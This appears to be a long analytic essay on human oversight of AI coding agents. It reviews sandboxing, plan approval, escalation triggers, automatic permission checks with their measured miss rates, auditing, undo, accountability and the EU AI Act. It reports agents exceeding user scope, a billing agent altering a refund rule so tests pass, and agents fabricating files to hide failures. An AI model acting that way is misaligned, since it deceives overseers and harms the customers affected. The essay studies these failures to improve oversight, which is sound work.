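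External limits fail when they restrict the wrong thing. The refund edit was in a folder that the agent was supposed to change, so no restriction on folders would have stopped it. The shop could have limited results instead, with a check that the agent could not change and that rejected any new version in which a full refund differed from the original payment. Somebody would have had to think of that check in advance, and a commitment such as mentoring students is much harder to turn into a permission or a test. Limits can also fail because the agent acts with someone else's authority, as Amazon's Kiro did.

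These limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. People who tire of this work may remove the limits altogether.

### Plans and escalation

Reviewing a plan lets a person settle important choices before any work depends on them, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But an agent may revise its plan when it meets an error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". Someone who approves only the plan has no control over what the agent does afterwards. The developer could require fresh approval for any departure from the plan, but either the agent or an outside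 check would have to recognise the departure.

Escalation passes selected decisions to a person and lets the rest go ahead. Baum and colleagues suggest triggers such as uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour. In Claude Code, when the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, the program ends the session.

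Such a count catches an agent that keeps pushing against a limit, but not one that is confidently wrong. The billing agent could have changed the rounding rule without being blocked once, and its uncertainty might also have been low, since all the tests passed.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it requests approval. When a simulated user had approved 95% of earlier requests, the agent skipped approval for low-risk plans but still requested it when there were signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files. This would save a careful user a lot of time. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, perhaps often without reading them, so an agent that learned from their approvals would treat nearly everyone as wanting fewer requests.

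### Automatic checks

An automatic check can examine every action and doesn't get tired. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's check was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026.

In this check, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. In an early evaluation, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified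 the action as one the user had consented to.

The comparison from real use matters more here than the experiment with planted commands, because it measures harm. In the flagged sessions that Anthropic analysed, the rate of serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the check. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was damage like deleting rows from a live database. The rate was lower with the check at every level of severity tested.

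These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions with the check about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two groups would have the same overall rate of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged each group. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, and users chose their own settings. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't establish that the check caused the difference.

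An independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were deliberately ambiguous. The system let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope, including actions of a kind that the check didn't examine. Among the 160 actions the check did examine, it missed 70.3% of those out of scope and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload was fundamentally different.

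Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why these checks miss so many out-of-scope actions. They ran the same 128 tasks on three products, whose checks approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a set of experiments, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's files. The check approved this, but nobody had said that only the user's own files should be deleted.

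Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed, before | After | Acceptable actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
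| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stronger model did not make up for the missing rules. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, and the product treats that as a block. In another set of tasks, the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 acceptable actions, up from 23.

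The three agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated. Much of what looked like a failure to check therefore happened because the agents hadn't been told what was allowed. A human reviewer who didn't know who owned which files would have had the same difficulty, although the user who gave the instruction might have known.

Most organisations would probably get a smaller improvement. Yang and colleagues derived the added rules from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete, which real instructions rarely are. The tasks also contained no attempts to deceive the checks. Even complete rules are only advisory if a product lets an estimate of risk override them. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually citing their limited scope or reversibility.

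### Auditing, monitoring and steering

Passi and Singh studied oversight in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can observe the relevant parts of its work, and have some control over it. Products often provide a pause button or an approval request without showing people enough of the system's abilities and work to judge when to use it.

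Auditing takes place after the agent has done the work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly, then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's, so the answer passed, but a different fly might have given a wrong answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Only a review of the agent's steps exposed the error.

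Such reviews take time even for small jobs. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Random audits would reduce the reading, but an audit still comes too late for an irreversible action.

Monitoring should catch problems while the work is under way. The lead researcher showed Passi and Singh a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should move in alternation. If the graph doesn't show this, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds, but it won't reveal every error. For example, if the agent moves data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers, each label can shift by one video frame and the graph will still look plausible. The team usually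 examined runs afterwards instead of watching them live, so the example is better evidence of what a useful cue looks like than of whether live monitoring works.

Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The laboratory compared short instructions with detailed ones in a small trial. The agent did slightly worse with the short ones, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Scientists also had to do more of the thinking in advance to write detailed instructions, which reduced the benefit of having an agent.

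Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found a similar range of work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this was because the developers had split their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, an explanation that wouldn't apply to an agent that works all night.

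The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Each correction also required another review, because the agent might have changed something else.

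Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Relying on tests is reasonable if someone has reviewed them, as several of the developers pointed out, but the refund error got through because of the billing agent's tests. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so developers with smaller budgets and less support may oversee their agents differently.

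### Stopping and undoing

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that correcting an agent in the middle of a task was unreliable. One had found that new directions seldom got the agent back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Restarting takes little effort only if the agent's unfinished work is easy to discard.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a test system that makes this automatic. If the approval step rejects a command, the system rolls the command back and tells the agent why. Approval can then be based on a command's actual effects instead of a guess from its text. Developers seem to want this kind of safety. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 users of coding agents, more than half said that if they were to give agents more autonomy, they wanted that autonomy to be bounded, observable and reversible.

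Undo can reverse changes only within the system that records them. It can restore a file, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read or recover money that someone has already spent. An organisation can make more actions reversible by delaying the final step, for example by holding an agent's emails for ten minutes or its refunds until the next morning, but someone or something still has to notice the mistake within that time. The shop could easily restore the previous day's billing code on the day of the refund edit, but three months later it would also have to work out which customers it had paid incorrectly.

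A stop control has to work independently of the agent. The commands the OpenClaw user sent from her phone depended on the agent. A stop control also has to leave things in a safe state. An agent stopped halfway through converting a database may leave half the refunds in dollars and half in cents.

### Who answers for a failure

When these arrangements fail, the nearest person often gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that an operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Passi and Singh apply the idea to users who have to supervise agents without the time, information or authority to do it well.

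Baum and colleagues think the person who delegates the work should still answer for what the agent does, even if that person did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering for it here means explaining and justifying it, which is different from deserving punishment. The distinction helps, but it could easily disappear in practice. A user who accepted a company's default settings had much less chance to take precautions than the company that chose them. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build agents to make them inspectable, and the organisations that use them to provide time, training and the authority to stop the work.

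Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a stronger case against relying on human oversight. Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require, and that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms. Green would instead require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead.

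Green's argument is strongest against policies that just add a person to approve decisions. It counts less against external limits on an agent or the ability to undo its actions, which don't depend on a reviewer's constant attention. His demand for evidence would be useful for those too, since an organisation can also be wrong about whether its sandbox or backup works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act falls somewhere between these positions. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. For most systems, they don't have to approve every action, and Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance may meet the requirement. But even if a provider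 supplies all these means of oversight, people may not use them well. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under the Act, Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone this date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that rewrites a shop's billing code would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

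### The Minab school strike

The most serious recent dispute over human control concerns Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. American forces used it during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kozlovski classes Maven as a decision-support system, meaning it recommends targets and people decide. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

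Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

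These accounts could all be partly true. Software can process old information as designed and still recommend a school as a target, and a person can make the final decision without the time or information to question it. A single reviewer checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each. The military presumably had many reviewers, but the public doesn't know how many, how long they spent on this target, or whether any of them could see that the intelligence was out of date.

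## How far findings about older automation apply to AI agents

Much of the evidence against relying on a reviewer comes from research with simulated gauges, radar screens and process plants. None of those machines planned its own work or wrote a summary of it. Anyone who uses this research to judge the oversight of AI agents relies on an argument like this:

1. The failures of attention, awareness and judgment come from a person's position as monitor of a machine that is usually right.
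2. People who oversee AI agents hold that position.
3. So the same failures should recur with AI agents.

Richard and colleagues apply findings about older automation to AI agents in military command. To explain why operators will struggle to supervise agents, they cite work from 1995 and 2014 on people who performed poorly when they took over from failed automation. None of that automation resembled a current agent. The inference is reasonable, but each of its premises is only partly true.

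### Does the position cause the failures?

The best support for the first premise is that the failures occur with very different equipment, and sometimes with no automation at all. Mackworth's observers became less attentive while watching a pointer on a dial, and people searching baggage missed rare targets without any automated aid. If these failures occur even without automation, the type of machine probably matters little. Changing the person's role has also eliminated one of the failures, since people whose only task was to watch the gauges weren't complacent about them.

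The experiments themselves cover a narrow range of people and settings, and most of those in Onnasch's meta-analysis tested only students.

Research on human-AI teams has similar limits. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a May 2026 review by Shaida Kargarnovin and colleagues, covers 104 experiments published between 2015 and 2025. Of these, 19% were set in games and entertainment, 12% in aviation and military operations, and 9% in healthcare. Another 22% studied teamwork in general rather than in a particular industry. None of the review's 13 categories is software development, and only eight of the experiments had autonomy as their main subject.

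Kargarnovin and colleagues chose a systematic review over a looser "scoping" review partly because a systematic review would assess the quality of the studies. They then made no formal appraisal because they thought the studies were too different to score with one instrument. That is a fair reason, but readers can't tell from the review which findings rest on good experiments. The review also excludes preprints and stops at August 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 experiments on coding agents. The reviewers call for studies that follow teams over long periods in real settings.

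Longer studies are possible. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a three-month study in which 62 military cadets worked with either a human or a robot assistant on command exercises. But the cadets were still students, with an average age of 19. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) criticize their own field for lacking requirements for effective research.

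Relying on student participants may be less of a problem for research on AI agents than it was for research on nuclear plants. Licensed plant operators have years of training that students lack, but many people who oversee an agent have no training in oversight, so a student at an unfamiliar control panel is a fairly good stand-in for them. Short sessions are a bigger problem because nobody can get as used to a machine in one afternoon as the Tempe operator did in 73 trips. Short experiments may well understate complacency as a result.

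### When a person plays the machine

In some experiments on human-AI teams, known as "Wizard of Oz" studies, participants believe they are dealing with a machine, but a hidden person controls what it says or does. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) describes crews who steered a spacecraft through a series of rings in a virtual environment. A video introduced one crew member, "Alice", as a state-of-the-art AI agent, but the same experimenter played Alice for every crew, using an electronically altered voice.

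In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a machine that participants believe is acting on its own. According to *Researching interactions between humans and machines*, this method gives researchers full control over what participants experience and lets them study abilities that no machine yet has. It can also give participants false ideas of what AI can do, and the exchange becomes partly communication between two people. *WoZ4U* adds that the hidden person often perceives more than a robot would and sometimes behaves quite inconsistently.

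Participants may also realize that the AI is a person. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), 13 people (10.4%) did so, mostly because the AI made a typing error or took too long to answer. The researchers excluded them from the analysis. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) reports 20 researchers' experience with the method. Nine named delays as a problem, and seven named keeping the operator hidden. One mentioned adding an occasional mistake on purpose, so that the participant would have to recover from it. Such a mistake depends on a person's guess about how a machine would fail, and an experimenter ten years ago might not have thought of a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation.

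These problems affect findings about trust, communication and teamwork much more than findings about monitoring. In the main experiments on complacency, automation bias and air traffic control, the automation was a program rather than a person playing the machine, and the researchers had set its failures in advance. The first premise is therefore better supported for missed errors than for what makes a good AI teammate.

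### How overseeing an agent differs

Some people oversee AI agents the way operators monitored older automation. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and one described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked, much as the Tempe operator streamed a television show. Others do more than monitor. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues also set limits for the agent beforehand and planned the work with it, which someone who only watches gauges can't do.

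The machine is different too. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, describe three kinds of uncertainty that earlier AI systems had only in a limited form:

- Trajectory uncertainty arises because an agent chooses and revises its steps as it goes. The billing agent's change to the rounding rule is an example.
- Epistemic uncertainty concerns what the agent produces. Its explanations and code can be fluent and coherent without resting on good evidence.
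- Regime uncertainty means that the "same" agent may behave differently next week, because of a new model, a new tool or something it has stored in memory.

Richard and colleagues give a military example of the last kind. An AI system keeps a picture of the battlefield up to date while one officer relieves another. It passes on its inferences and observations without marking which is which, so the new officer can't judge how reliable the picture is. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. In another of their scenarios, a system reorders a commander's priorities, and its output looks the same whether it is responding to fresh intelligence or misreading what the commander wants.

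Several of the differences between older automation and AI agents would make the old failures worse, so they don't count against applying the older findings to agents. An agent's well-written explanation is more tempting to accept in place of evidence than the simple prompts in the 1999 flight experiment were. When an agent is more skilled than its overseer, the overseer has what Bainbridge in 1983 called an impossible task.

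Two differences between AI agents and older automation could make the failures milder. Planning with an agent keeps the person involved in decisions, and Endsley and Kiris found that people lost less awareness when they kept more control over decisions. Frequent changes to an agent might also keep overseers alert, since participants in the 1993 complacency experiment caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied. But this helps only if overseers notice the changes, and an update may not be visible to them.

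### What carries over from team situation awareness

Lou and colleagues build on team situation awareness, which extends Endsley's three levels (perception, understanding and anticipation) from one person to a group whose members need compatible pictures of the situation. They think the levels still apply to agents, but people have to be aware of different things. Perception now includes noticing that an agent has changed course, understanding includes knowing how it has divided up the task, and anticipation includes predicting how it will weigh one goal against another. They call agreement about this last point "projection congruence". In the billing session, the developer and the agent would have disagreed about what to do if passing the tests meant changing people's refunds.

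Lou and colleagues doubt that working together will bring a person's and an AI agent's understanding of the work closer. It tends to do so in human teams, where members compare what they expected with what happened and correct each other. But an agent may revise its understanding faster than a person can follow, and an early misunderstanding can shape every later step. A correction may stop applying once the agent's priorities shift. The person is also partly reacting to the agent's earlier output, so each can end up confirming the other's mistake. Lou and colleagues use the term "oversight decoupling" for cases where the person and agent agree about the state of the work, but the person can't see how the agent's way of making decisions has changed.

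The paper is a commentary without new data, and much of it is research questions. Two experiments in the Kargarnovin review give it some support. Bansal and colleagues found that updates meant to make an AI system more accurate could make the team perform worse, because the system no longer behaved as users had learned to expect. Kelly and colleagues found that people overestimated their AI teammates and expected one that was good at one type of problem to be good at others. Even with repeated feedback, they never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses. These studies date from 2019 and 2023, so they aren't conclusive for current agents, which change more often and do a wider range of work.

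Lou and colleagues suggest requiring agents to get new approval before they go beyond their original task, commit resources irreversibly or delegate to another system. People would then make decisions at sensible points, but the safeguard still depends on someone reading the requests.

### Help that older machines couldn't give

An operator in 1983 could get readings from a process computer but not a plain-English explanation of why it had opened a valve. An AI agent that has taken 600 actions can summarise them, answer questions about any of them and review another agent's work. At least some of these abilities probably make oversight easier.

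Some evidence suggests that people and agents can make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although they became less aware of the rest of the page. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more planted dangerous commands than the company's human testers did.

Help from the agent under review is less reliable. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed from a web agent's work made people more confident when they missed an error. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but they argue that explanations can be wrong and that reading them critically takes the same abilities that heavy use of agents may erode. Agents can also mislead an operator in a way that a faulty gauge can't, by writing a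 plausible report of work they never did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that ran into obstacles hid the failure by substituting other sources or fabricating files.

A separate checker avoids part of this problem, but it gives the overseer a second system to monitor. The checker is also right most of the time, so the first premise applies to it too.

### Which findings have held up

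The main claims from the older research stand roughly as follows:

| Claim | Standing with AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People miss errors that nothing signals, and feel confident anyway | Replicated | Participants left 43 of 71 silent errors in place, usually with high confidence |
| People accept a machine's bad proposal with the evidence in front of them | Replicated | Testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands |
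| A better display can save time without improving accuracy | Replicated, in one small study | Twelve people found a web agent's errors faster but judged its answers about as well |
| People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer | Plausible but untested | Experiments with agents have used frequent errors or a single planted one |
| People take over less well when more of the task is automated | Plausible but untested | Researchers still dispute this for trained crews |
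| Overseers lose the skills they need | Plausible but untested | The best evidence comes from doctors using AI, not from people overseeing agents |
| Seeing a system fail makes people check it more carefully | Doubtful as a lasting effect | Participants caught 40% of silent errors that came after a visible failure and 39% of those that came before one |
| People learn a machine's weaknesses with practice | Doubtful | Agents change, and experience with them didn't help people find silent errors |
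| Laboratory timings apply, such as a 12-second delay in taking over | Doubtful | Reviewing code and separating aircraft are very different tasks |

The three experiments behind the "replicated" rows show that overseers of agents miss a great deal, but not that these people would have made fewer mistakes by doing the work themselves. The 1999 flight experiment could show that the computer aid was causing errors because it had a comparison group without the aid. None of the three agent experiments had a comparable group that did the same work without an agent, so the first premise is still largely untested for agents.

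### A test of rare errors

The claim about rare errors is probably the most urgent to test, because errors should become rarer as agents improve.

Researchers could hire 80 developers to maintain the same online shop's software for twelve weeks, alongside their other work. Each developer would review 600 changes by a coding agent, about ten per working day, and could run the code and question the agent. The researchers would record the changes in advance so that experts could remove the agent's own errors, which would otherwise make errors more common than planned in both groups.

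The researchers would randomly assign half the developers to review changes with a planted silent error in one of every 100, and the other half to review changes with one in every ten. Both groups would see the same six errors at the same points, and the researchers would compare the groups only on those six. They would also count how often each group rejected sound changes, to tell whether reviewers had become worse at recognising errors or just less willing to reject changes. Participants would not see their results until the end, because feedback seems to improve detection.

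Forty developers with six errors each would give 240 results per group, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40% to 25%, assuming that results from the same developer are modestly correlated (0.1). At five minutes per change and $100 an hour, the reviewing would cost about $400,000, which is a lot for a psychology laboratory but not for a company that sells agents.

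A third group could review the set of changes in which errors are rare, but without the agent's summaries or answers. If this group caught fewer errors than the reviewers who had them, agents would be giving overseers help that older automation couldn't. If it caught more, the summaries would be part of the reason reviewers miss errors.

If the catch rate fell when errors were rare, short experiments would overstate how often people catch a reliable agent's errors. If it stayed the same, that would be evidence that rarity doesn't have a large effect in this kind of work, perhaps because a refund test gives a developer the same result however rarely the agent makes mistakes.
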